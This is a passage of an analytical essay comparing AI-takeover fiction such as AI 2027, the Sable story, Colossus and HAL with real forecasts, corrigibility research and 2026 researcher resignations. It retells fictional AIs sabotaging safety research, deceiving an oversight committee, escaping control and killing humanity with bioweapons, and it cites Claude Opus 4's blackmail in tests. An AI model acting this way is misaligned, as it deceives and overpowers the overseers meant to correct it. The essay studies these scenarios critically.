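Sable hides this conclusion. Copies of it get out of Galvanic's control, and it acquires money and human helpers, many of whom don't know who they work for. It still needs people to run the power stations and chip factories, so it releases a disease that causes cancer, and people turn to AI for treatments. Robots replace the workers who die, and governments supply more and more computing power to fight the disease. When Sable no longer needs human labour, it remakes the earth for its own purposes and nobody survives.

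Sable, which has no grudge against anyone, wins people's cooperation as CelestAI does, by creating conditions in which they need it. They therefore hand over much of their control willingly and for good reasons.

The story's technical claim is that safety training may work only for the kinds of thinking it covered. The agent that kept running to the coin's old position failed in a similar way, because what it had learned no longer fit after its environment changed. The plot also assumes that the AI's thinking changes in a single night without anyone noticing. If the change were more gradual, the AI's makers might see the safety training fail while the system was still weak enough to correct. Gwern makes the same assumption about HQU, but *AI 2027* does not. In that story, people catch the AI in time and then have to decide what to do.

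### The committee vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story offered as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee who now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Scott Alexander is a well-known blogger. The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would follow from the previous period, then scrapped the result and did it again.

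A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at this research than any human and about fifty times as fast. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, has stolen an earlier model and is two months behind.

In *AI 2027*, the AI company OpenBrain has written a set of principles for its models, called the Spec, which does not include any instruction for Agent-4 to seek power. But most of the training rewards success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow area it cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up liking success and technical progress, and it regards the Spec the way a profit-minded chief executive regards regulations. It doesn't need to escape, because OpenBrain is going to let it design its successor, Agent-5, and it plans to make that successor loyal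 to Agent-4.

An older model then finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. Tools for reading Agent-4's internal activity show that it thinks about deception and takeover even when its work does not call for it. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 even for its computer security. Someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Amid the uproar, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests extra safety training and monitoring, which would hardly delay the company's work.

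In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence, which is easy because the members have already decided that things are probably fine. China's leader, now frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President turns him down because America is winning.

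Senior officials soon talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. The government lets it direct a huge robot-building programme. When there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon and sends probes into space. Afterwards it keeps some engineered creatures, as different from humans as corgis are from wolves, who sit in offices and approve of everything it does. Training had rewarded Agent-4 for impressing its evaluators, and the creatures' approval still satisfies that proxy objective once nobody can correct it.

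In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes the other way and OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down. Outside researchers join the project, which switches to models whose reasoning people can read. These models help build a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. China's superintelligence is misaligned, but it cooperates with the Americans in exchange for resources in distant space. Life becomes rich and mostly pleasant because the committee happens to use its power well.

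In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes this outcome as close to "technofeudalism" because a few dozen executives and officials hold the power. Rodriguez and Cox call it an irreversible concentration of power. Most people lose control of the future in both endings. In the second, they lose it to other people, which is roughly what Tom Davidson expects if developers solve alignment.

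The endings are not equally good forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues arrived at the race ending without aiming for it. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one. It was harder to write, since they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point. They also say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

### An AI that wants only to be corrected

The superintelligence in the slowdown ending obeys a committee, so a great deal depends on who its members are. *Red Heart*, a thriller by Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher Max Harms, raises the same problem in a secret Chinese project to build a corrigible AI.

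The idea comes from his own research. In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), a series of essays, Harms argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. An AI with any other goal would have a reason to resist changes to that goal, as Prime Intellect did when it locked Lawrence out, but an AI whose only goal is to be correctable has no other goal to protect.

Harms also expects this design to tolerate small mistakes, because an AI that is almost corrigible should help its makers find and repair the remaining fault. Nobody has yet shown that training can reliably produce such a system. Even if it could, the system would serve whoever has the authority to correct it, and a government could use it against its rivals or its own citizens. Sledge gave up corrigibility when he built the humanoids in order to prevent this kind of misuse. Harms's proposal keeps corrigibility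 and so relies on people to restrain one another.

### How the dates have held up

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers about its authors' forecast. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, but they did not think AGI would probably arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 25% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and the rest later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. Alexander advised readers to treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five of the futures he could imagine would be slower.

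Kokotajlo's forecasts first moved later, then earlier again. The 2025 figures in the table are from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The next figure is from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last is from a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

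| Date of forecast | Milestone | When Kokotajlo expected it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 |

*The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, appeared while the predicted dates were moving later. Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that Kokotajlo now shared his doubt that it would come this decade. He added that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry at having been misled. Kokotajlo's later forecasts have made Marcus's description of his views out of date.

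His team has also compared the story with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written with Brendan Halstead, put it at 70–90%. By then the prediction that AI would automate much of programming in early 2026 looked very good. But China had apparently not merged its AI projects, and the results of a survey that the team had used to predict growing public concern about AI had barely changed.

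The latest change followed a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. Eli Lifland, another of the story's authors, then moved his median forecast for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. He wrote that reality was five months ahead of the story on this measure. Mowshowitz thinks the team has gone slightly too far and puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at a little under half.

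Naam disagrees much more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He points to OpenAI's own figures on work inside the company, which is messier than benchmark tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the story predicts. METR and Naam are measuring different things, and AI could be speeding up research while failing at many long, messy jobs.

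These comparisons are a fair test of the story's account of AI abilities, which has done well for something so specific. They provide little support for its account of the takeover, because correctly guessing when AI would write most of a company's code does not make it more likely that the AI will scheme or that a committee will ignore the evidence. Real diplomacy has already diverged somewhat from the story, in which American officials brush off China's approaches, as the two governments have agreed to hold talks.

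### Rivals instead of inventors

In older stories, the machine usually has a maker. Sledge, Forbin and Lawrence each believe they created theirs, and each could point to a decision that went wrong. Agent-4 comes out of ordinary training at a large company, and no single person chose its goals. OpenBrain's written principles contain no careless phrase like Hanna's "and ponies", but Agent-4 learned something other than those principles. This is closer to how real models acquire their aims.

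In these stories, competition replaces pride as the reason people press ahead with AI. OpenBrain's leaders are interested in a pause, but they believe it could hand the future to China. The MoogleBook researcher has a conference deadline. This motive is older than the modern setting suggests. Butler's treatise already described people whom competition forced to adopt new machinery, and the Cold War produced both Colossus and AM. But events move faster at OpenBrain than they do for Forbin, who has time to look back on his life's work and worry about it. OpenBrain's best researchers go to bed each night and wake to another week's worth of progress, made mostly by AI. They work longer and longer hours because they know these are the last months in which their labour will matter.

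Remorse is rare in these stories partly because the people who see the danger don't make the decisions. OpenBrain's safety team warns the committee and loses the vote, so it has no cause for remorse. The executives who win the vote think they have fixed the problem. Kokotajlo shows more feeling about real companies than his characters show about OpenBrain. In November 2026 he wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

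Speed also limits what oversight can do. Forster's characters have years to complain about the music. Agent-4's copies make about a year of progress every week, so a committee that took a month to hear the evidence would be judging a system about four years out of date by the old pace of research. In Gwern's story, LevAIthan's auditors are conscientious but too slow to make a difference. Careful people are quick enough in *AI 2027*, where two committee members could have reversed the decision by changing sides.

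Craig Stanfill, who has a doctorate in computer science and spent forty years building AI, tells the story differently. The villain of his novel *Carbon Zero* (2026) is the head of a Boston AI company. His AI, Xerxes, escapes onto the world's servers and captures other AI agents but, according to Townhall, stays under its creator's control. The novel is therefore about a man misusing AI, and the remedy would be to stop him.

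### The trouble with one vivid path

A detailed story can make an unlikely chain of events feel probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second event cannot be likelier than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. But the forecasters gave the second an average chance of 0.47% and the first only 0.14%, because the invasion offered a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

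Takeover stories contain many such steps. If a plot has ten, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole plot is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Marcus made this objection when *AI 2027* came out. He saw "some very small probability" of events going exactly as described, but thought it far more likely that they would not. Even so, one reader commented on the AI Alignment Forum that *AI 2027* had made its timeline "feel more plausible".

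Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that vagueness is worse. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wrote the story because they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. They acknowledge that a concrete story shows one of many possible futures, and they planned prizes for the best alternatives. Their colleague Steven Veld wrote an alternative, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind it. Detail also makes errors easier to see, and the team could discover that it was wrong about China because it had made a specific claim.

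Yudkowsky and Soares answer differently, arguing that the ending is easier to predict than the events that lead to it. A chess player facing a far stronger opponent can be confident of losing without knowing which moves the opponent will make. They think Sable's particular methods do not matter, because a superintelligence would find some way to win.

This is a sound reply to the arithmetic. If there were a hundred separate routes to the same disaster, each with a 0.3% chance, the total would be 30%, even though each story was almost certainly false. But someone would have to count the routes to safety as well, and a writer could easily tell a hundred stories in which a technician checks the logs and stops HQU. The comparison with chess also assumes that the AI is already far stronger than people and playing against them. Critics doubt that AI will become that strong, and the story cannot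 settle the question because its plot depends on the assumption that it will.

This objection applies less to *AI 2027* than to the story of Sable, because the ending of *AI 2027* depends on a vote midway through, and it shows what follows from each result. A reader can reject the robots and the bioweapon and still ask how a real company would behave if it had circumstantial evidence against its most valuable model and a competitor two months behind.

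Marcus also complains that stories like this amount to marketing, because they suggest that AGI is close and so help AI companies raise money. The team says it does not want to hype AI, and its next scenario would make poor marketing because it proposes slowing AI down. Unlike the earlier story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes what the team thinks people should do. It proposes that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario and wants to spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in a single year.

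### A story inside a risk model

Risk analysts also use such stories. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six kinds of catastrophe from a hazard to an event and then to a consequence. For an engineered disease, the hazard is an AI with the relevant biological abilities, the event is the release of the disease, and the consequence is mass injury and death. An analyst can then look for points where a safeguard would stop the sequence.

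Chin uses *AI 2027* to illustrate sudden loss of control. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is its creation of bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin turned to fiction because people who warn of this risk usually argue that disaster is the default result once a misaligned superintelligence exists, without describing how it would physically happen.

Chin accepts that some readers will find the fictional route unrealistic, but thinks this matters less because nearly all the useful safeguards come before the AI acts in the physical world. If developers stop when their models get close to automating AI research to a dangerous degree, it makes no difference whether the AI would later have used drones. Chin assigns no probabilities, and says that each pathway is only one example and other scenarios are plausible.

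An analyst choosing safeguards shouldn't rely on a single story, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another. A rule that halts development when AI gets close to automating research would have stopped OpenBrain months before the committee met, because the company knew what its models could do. It would not have stopped HQU, which acquired its dangerous abilities halfway through a single night's training, before anyone could test it. The limit on large training runs in Gwern's story also fails, because HQU's run is too small. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a study by the European think tank CFG, uses several deliberately different scenarios so that policymakers can test each proposal against all of them and keep those that work in more than one.

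## How typical these stories are, and whether fiction can teach about AI risk

In nearly all the stories from Forster to *AI 2027*, people lose control of a machine. These stories help readers study how control might fail, as crash reports help engineers study how aircraft fail. But crash reports don't show how often flights arrive safely. Researchers have surveyed AI fiction more widely, though all their surveys have serious limits.

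### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The last column of the table adds an example of each pair.

| Hope | Fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*: nobody dies for good, and Caroline stops considering herself human |
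| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | "With Folded Hands": humanoids do all the work, and Underhill has nothing left to do |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | "The Machine Stops": buttons bring Vashti everything, and she cannot see why her son wants her company |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | *Colossus*: a president wants an unbeatable deterrent, and it takes over his country |

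Whether a machine fulfils the hope or the fear depends on whether people can control it. Underhill's clumsy old android makes his life easier because it stops when he tells it to, while the humanoids make him redundant because they don't.

In a lecture for the University of Cambridge, Dihal explained why the hopes turn into fears so easily. A machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil the hopes, and those qualities would also give it the autonomy to refuse. This fits Čapek's robots, who rebel after a scientist makes them more human. It fits the humanoids less well, because the trouble is that they won't stop serving people.

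The four pairs describe what people hope and fear, but they do not show how many stories end badly.

### Bodies and extremes

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, held four workshops with a Cambridge research centre and published the conclusions in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars and journalists. The report is a summary of expert discussion, not a systematic review, and deals mainly with the English-speaking West.

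The participants found that fiction usually gives intelligent machines human bodies because people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need actors. Portrayals also tend to be either wildly hopeful or melodramatically bleak. A perfect world makes a dull story, and studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes.

Compared with this, the best-known stories about losing control are unusual. Forster's Machine, Colossus, HAL, Prime Intellect and Agent-4 have no human body, and most have no face for an actor to play. They resemble real AI systems, which are mostly software, more than the Terminator does.

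Apart from *R.U.R.*, all these stories were also written in English. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat, and suggests that Japanese fiction more often shows intelligent machines as friends or tools. Another Japanese example is Tetsujin-28, a giant remote-controlled robot. It has no will of its own, so the danger is that the wrong person will get the controls.

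### SciFi-Benchmark

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tried to measure how well fictional machines behave. They asked a language model to list films, television series, novels and scientific books in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, and it produced 824 titles. The model then described the key moments in each, what the machine did, and what else it could have done. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

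The model did all this from memory and made mistakes. For example, it described Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, as launching its missiles to protect the planet, when in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself.

Three people then judged 264 of the answers, covering 51 questions, as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgment 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to say whether each answer was desirable, matched it 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when given an amended version of Asimov's Three Laws to apply.

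The figure for fiction is much weaker than the number 824 suggests, because all 51 questions come from six works: *2001*, *R.U.R.*, Asimov's "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is not fiction. If each question includes one decision by the original machine, the only count that gives 21.2% is 7 out of 33. A different set of six works could easily have given a very different result.

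The comparison with Gemini is also uneven, because the fictional machines were scored on what they did and Gemini on recognising good behaviour. Claude Opus 4 could presumably have labelled blackmail as undesirable, but it usually resorted to blackmail when Anthropic put it under pressure.

Sermanet and colleagues also used a model to tag the reasons for bad decisions across 783 works. The most common were misinterpreting instructions (14.8%), utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%, and hatred was not in the top ten. If the tags are roughly right, HAL is much more typical of fictional machines than AM is.

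They conclude that real AI is unlikely to misunderstand people as badly as fictional AI does, because general intelligence includes common sense. Modern models do understand instructions well. But CelestAI understands people extremely well and still turns them into ponies, because knowing what they want doesn't change its goal.

### Living with the Minds

English-language fiction also has plenty of friendlier machines. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer helps the Moon's colonists win their independence. In Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people spend years raising digital creatures that depend on them completely. The humans in Chiang's story have nearly all the power, and the worry is how they will use it.

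The best-known example is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. AIs called Minds run a galaxy-wide civilisation whose citizens live for centuries and lack nothing. Banks keeps this paradise from being dull by setting much of the action at its edges, where the Culture meddles in harsher societies.

On the strict definition, the people of the Culture have lost control, since they could not take power back from the Minds if they wanted to. But they can leave, they can risk their lives for fun, and the Minds normally refuse to read anyone's thoughts without permission. Williamson's humanoids allow people none of these freedoms. The Culture is therefore a useful test of the view that losing control is bad in itself, and not only because of what the machines might do next. It is less useful for working out how to build the Minds, because the novels start from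 the premise that the Minds are benevolent.

### Why stories are not data

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that when he tried to talk about advanced AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and Asimov's robots. They treated these stories as past cases, he writes, as if the war in *The Terminator* had really happened on some other planet. He once made the same mistake. In an argument about brain implants, he indignantly explained that a character from a Vernor Vinge novel was not very powerful because the man had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character was fictional.

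His main argument is that fiction leads people to consider one possible future without the evidence needed to single it out. Suppose a description of the future of AI consists of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first dangerous system has a body and whether anyone notices it in time. There are 2^20 possible combinations, or about a million. Each piece of evidence that settles one question halves the number, so it takes 20 such pieces to single out one future. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one combination without any of that evidence, and the discussion then neglects the others.

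Novelists have to choose definite details, even when many outcomes are possible. Yudkowsky points out that a hero cannot creep into an alien spaceship carrying a weapon that is a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Novelists also have to entertain, and Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films never show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, because it would be no fun to watch. So fiction may make disaster look too common and too easy to fight.

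Clarke's HAL shows that Yudkowsky is right that fiction is not evidence. HAL resists being switched off because Clarke decided that it should, so its resistance does not show that a real AI would do the same. Clarke's two novels explain the killings differently, and nobody can examine HAL to find out which explanation is correct. Anthropic, by contrast, could repeat its blackmail tests without the threat of replacement and compare how often blackmail occurred.

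The same warning applies to hopeful stories. The Free Press reports that Elon Musk has credited Banks with his ideas about the impact of AI. The Minds are kind because a novelist wrote them that way, and HAL is dangerous for the same reason.

### Insight, thought experiment and rehearsal

Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, replied to Yudkowsky in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010). He accepted that stories provide little evidence but argued that they can provide insight, often by raising a possibility the reader should have considered but had not. Human beings, unlike a perfect reasoner, have not already thought of everything, so a story can help by giving them more possibilities to check.

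Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" is a good example of how fiction can alert readers to a possibility. Many readers will never have thought that a machine under test might persuade the other machines to give the same answers. A tester who has read the story may decide to question systems separately, though the story does not make such persuasion any more likely to happen.

A good story can draw more attention to a possibility than it deserves. One commenter on Dai's post had found George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* amazingly useful, but later decided that it had made them too paranoid. Another thought that people should rely on serious analysis for this instead of storytelling.

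A story can also serve as a thought experiment. Chiang said in Gamereactor's *The science, the fiction, the thought* (2026) that philosophical questions can seem too abstract to care about, and that science fiction puts characters in a world where the answers matter. In Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2", an AI is instructed to make people as happy as possible without altering their minds. The instruction sounds reasonable, but as a result Stephen Grass wakes up on Mars without his wife. Readers can use the story to test what they value, whether or not anyone could ever build such an AI.

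The novelist Ken Liu defends science fiction as a whole in similar terms. In *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom* (2026), an interview with Schneider, he calls it mythology rather than prophecy and says writers like Shelley last because they gave people metaphors to think with. Asimov might have objected that Shelley's metaphor made people think badly about robots.

Others value fiction as practice. *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), also a post on LessWrong, describes how its writer's reactions to disasters that never happened still inform real decisions. A reader of "With Folded Hands" can practise by asking when to refuse the humanoids. A reader who sees that the time to refuse is the first evening might think harder before accepting a free trial of a product that is difficult to cancel. But the practice is easier than a real decision, because readers know from the first page that a science-fiction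 story about robots will probably go wrong. Aurora has only seen that the housework is done, so she has less reason to refuse.

### Who owns the machine?

Some critics object that stories about machines seizing power distract attention from the people who already have it. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (*SFRA Review*, 2024), Walton imagines a country where massacres happen daily and writers of a popular kind of story ask readers to sympathise with the murderers' weapons. These writers wonder what would happen if "we" lost control of the weapons, and by "we" they mean both the killers and the victims.

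Walton argues that AI already helps some people at the expense of others, for example through surveillance, automated decisions about people's lives, and the energy that data centres use. These harms do not resemble an uprising, so stories about uprisings make them harder to describe. Walton compares AI fiction to a charming, semi-retired expert who has not kept up with the field but keeps correcting people who have. Most recent stories are still about whether machines can feel or will rebel, and few deal with how machine learning works.

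Even careful writers find this hard. Peter Watts's "Malak" (2010) follows an armed drone that turns against its commanders. Watts insists that the drone feels nothing, but he also writes that it hesitates, and Walton argues that words like this give it a mind anyway. Walton praises some exceptions, including stories by Liu and several Chinese writers, and expected in 2024 that the situation might soon change.

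The historian Jill Lepore also wants to know who gave the robots their power. In an interview with Kane in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (2026), she names "The Machine Stops" as her favourite of the older stories and calls some of this fiction terrifyingly prescient. Forster explains very well why people hand over power, but nobody in his story owns the Machine or makes money from it, and even the Central Committee seems helpless. A reader who used the story as a guide to present-day AI would look for dependence and decay and might never ask who profits from it.

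That is a fair criticism of Forster, but it does not apply to all fiction about losing control. Williamson's humanoids take Underhill's business through a free trial, a bank and a bankruptcy court. In "Little Lost Robot", U.S. Robots weakens a safety rule under pressure from a customer.

Chiang has made a related argument since at least 2017, when Salon reported his view that Silicon Valley's capitalists had imagined superintelligent AI as "a devil in their own image". Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that a company pursuing money resembles a machine pursuing paperclips, but thought both were examples of a more general pattern, since evolution similarly pursues reproduction and politics pursues votes. If he is right, the resemblance is a reason to worry about both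 companies and machines.

In October 2026 the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, asked Chiang how to write about conscious machines without helping technology companies promote their chatbots. He said it was easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it helps labour against capital. He blamed people in the technology industry for misreadings, and suggested that writers could still take up the subject by setting stories in the distant future or an alternate past, or by writing about an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible. The complaint that Silicon Valley turns science fiction into hype is mainly Anders's.

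Chiang came closer to the distraction argument when he spoke to Gamereactor that summer. He said the question in science fiction used to be whether people should hand their decisions to a machine, and that there were good arguments on both sides. He thinks the question now is whether to hand them to Amazon, and that the answer is clearly no. In his view, today's AI is a tool of corporate power, and corporations use talk of thinking machines as a "smokescreen".

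A customer who lets an AI assistant make decisions is trusting the company behind it, but Chiang's contrast assumes that the company controls its machine. In "The Evitable Conflict", U.S. Robots built the Machines, and its research director cannot check what they are doing. The Machines would have just as much power if the company were taken away from its owners. OpenAI also owned the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and they were doing something it had tried to prevent.

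## Guilt, oversight and benevolence in the stories and in technical accounts

The table compares eleven of the stories, from Forster to *AI 2027*. The row for *2001* also draws on its sequel, and the row for *AI 2027* describes the "race" ending.

| Story | Who built the machine | What the builder feels | How oversight fails | What the machine wants | How fast control goes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
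| "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Engineers, long dead | Unknown | Nobody understands the whole Machine, and complaints lead nowhere | Nothing, as far as anyone can tell | Over generations | The Machine stops, and almost everyone who depends on it dies |
| "Little Lost Robot" (1947) | U.S. Robots | Calvin is alarmed, Bogert is not | The company secretly weakens a safety rule | To stay hidden | At once, but over one robot only | Black destroys the robot |
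| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Sledge, alone | Guilt before he builds it, regret afterwards | Sledge seals the directive against any change | To serve and obey people and guard them from harm | Soon after a free trial, town by town | People sit idle, and surgeons remove Sledge's memories |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | U.S. Robots, with the help of earlier machines | Calvin is hopeful | No human can check the Machines' reasoning | Humanity's good, and so their own survival | Before anyone notices | The Machines stay in charge |
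| *Colossus* (1966) | Forbin and thousands of others | Unease beforehand, horror afterwards | The design leaves out an off switch | Peace under its own control | Soon after activation | Colossus rules the world |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Three governments | Unknown | People hand over a war too complicated for them | Revenge | Suddenly, when AM becomes self-aware | One survivor suffers without end |
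| *2001* (1968) | Chandra and others | Loyalty to HAL | Officials hide HAL's secret orders from the crew | To finish the mission and avoid disconnection | Within days | Bowman disconnects HAL after four deaths |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (1994) | Lawrence | Pride and love, then sorrow | Lawrence does not use the circuit breakers | To follow the Three Laws | In one night | Cyberspace collapses, apparently leaving two people |
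| *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) | Hanna | She accepts the result and emigrates | Nobody can change the goal after launch | To satisfy human values through friendship and ponies | Gradually, one consent at a time | Contented ponies live on after Earth is gone |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) | A MoogleBook researcher | Nothing, because he never finds out | The run is too small to need approval, and nobody watches it | Reward | Escape in a night, extinction within weeks | Everyone dies |
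| *AI 2027* (2025) | OpenBrain, with the help of earlier models | Executives are confident, safety staff are alarmed | A committee votes to keep using a suspect model | Success and technical progress | Over months | Everyone dies |

"Little Lost Robot" and *2001* are the only two of these stories in which people regain control by their own efforts and the rest of humanity survives. The machine is at a remote base in the first and on a ship in the second, where a few people who know it well can reach it.

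### Who feels guilty, and when

A single builder such as Sledge, Forbin or Lawrence is useful to a novelist because he understands the machine, has a reason to fight it and can be blamed for it. His remorse rarely helps anyone. Lawrence feels it too late, Forbin cannot prove his doubts, and guilt leads Sledge to build a machine that nobody can correct.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, is the real scientist who most resembles these characters. In May 2023, after leaving Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

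When Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, a reporter asked whether he had regrets. He said he did not feel guilty of doing something he knew was wrong. He would do the same again in the same circumstances, but he feared that systems more intelligent than people would eventually take control. Victor Frankenstein makes a similar distinction on his deathbed, when he regrets making the creature but does not blame himself for how he acted. Victor's case is much weaker, since he hid his work and ran away from the creature, while Hinton published his work and warned people about the danger.

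Hinton's excuse is probably true for one person acting alone. Suppose five laboratories are working on the same discovery, and each has an even chance of making it this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If one laboratory gives up, the chance falls only to about 94%. Each laboratory can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, but if all five withdrew, nobody would make the discovery. Sledge could have made a similar excuse, because scientists abroad also saw how to turn his mathematics into a weapon, but he blamed himself anyway.

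The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about a related difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). When many people contribute to a government's decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, and each can blame the others. Thompson thought an official should still answer for what he contributed, unless he could not have known better or had no real choice.

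Many people share the work of developing AI. Researchers publish methods, engineers design the training, contractors rate the answers and executives decide when to release the model. Safety rules also involve many parties, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* warns that companies and governments may each leave the rules to someone else, so that nobody feels responsible for setting them.

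The pioneers also disagree about what they have done. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Speaking to the BBC in 2023, Bengio said he felt lost over his life's work, while LeCun called fears of AI threatening humanity ridiculous. None of the stories in the table has inventors who share credit for a machine but disagree about whether it is dangerous.

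### The resignations of 2026

Several researchers issued public warnings when they left AI companies in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted his resignation letter on February 9. He wrote that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He gave no single reason for leaving, but Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that he described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising strategy, which included placing ads in ChatGPT, according to Global News.

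In September, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). According to an AI-generated summary from the OECD (2026), he feared that the leading companies were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligent systems that improve themselves. According to the same summary, Anthropic's head of alignment, who stayed, shared some of this concern and admitted that the company had no clear solution.

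Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. More senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, so Fortune attributes the difference to Coxon's reach and to a public more willing to listen. The number of views measures attention, and many of those readers may have disagreed with him.

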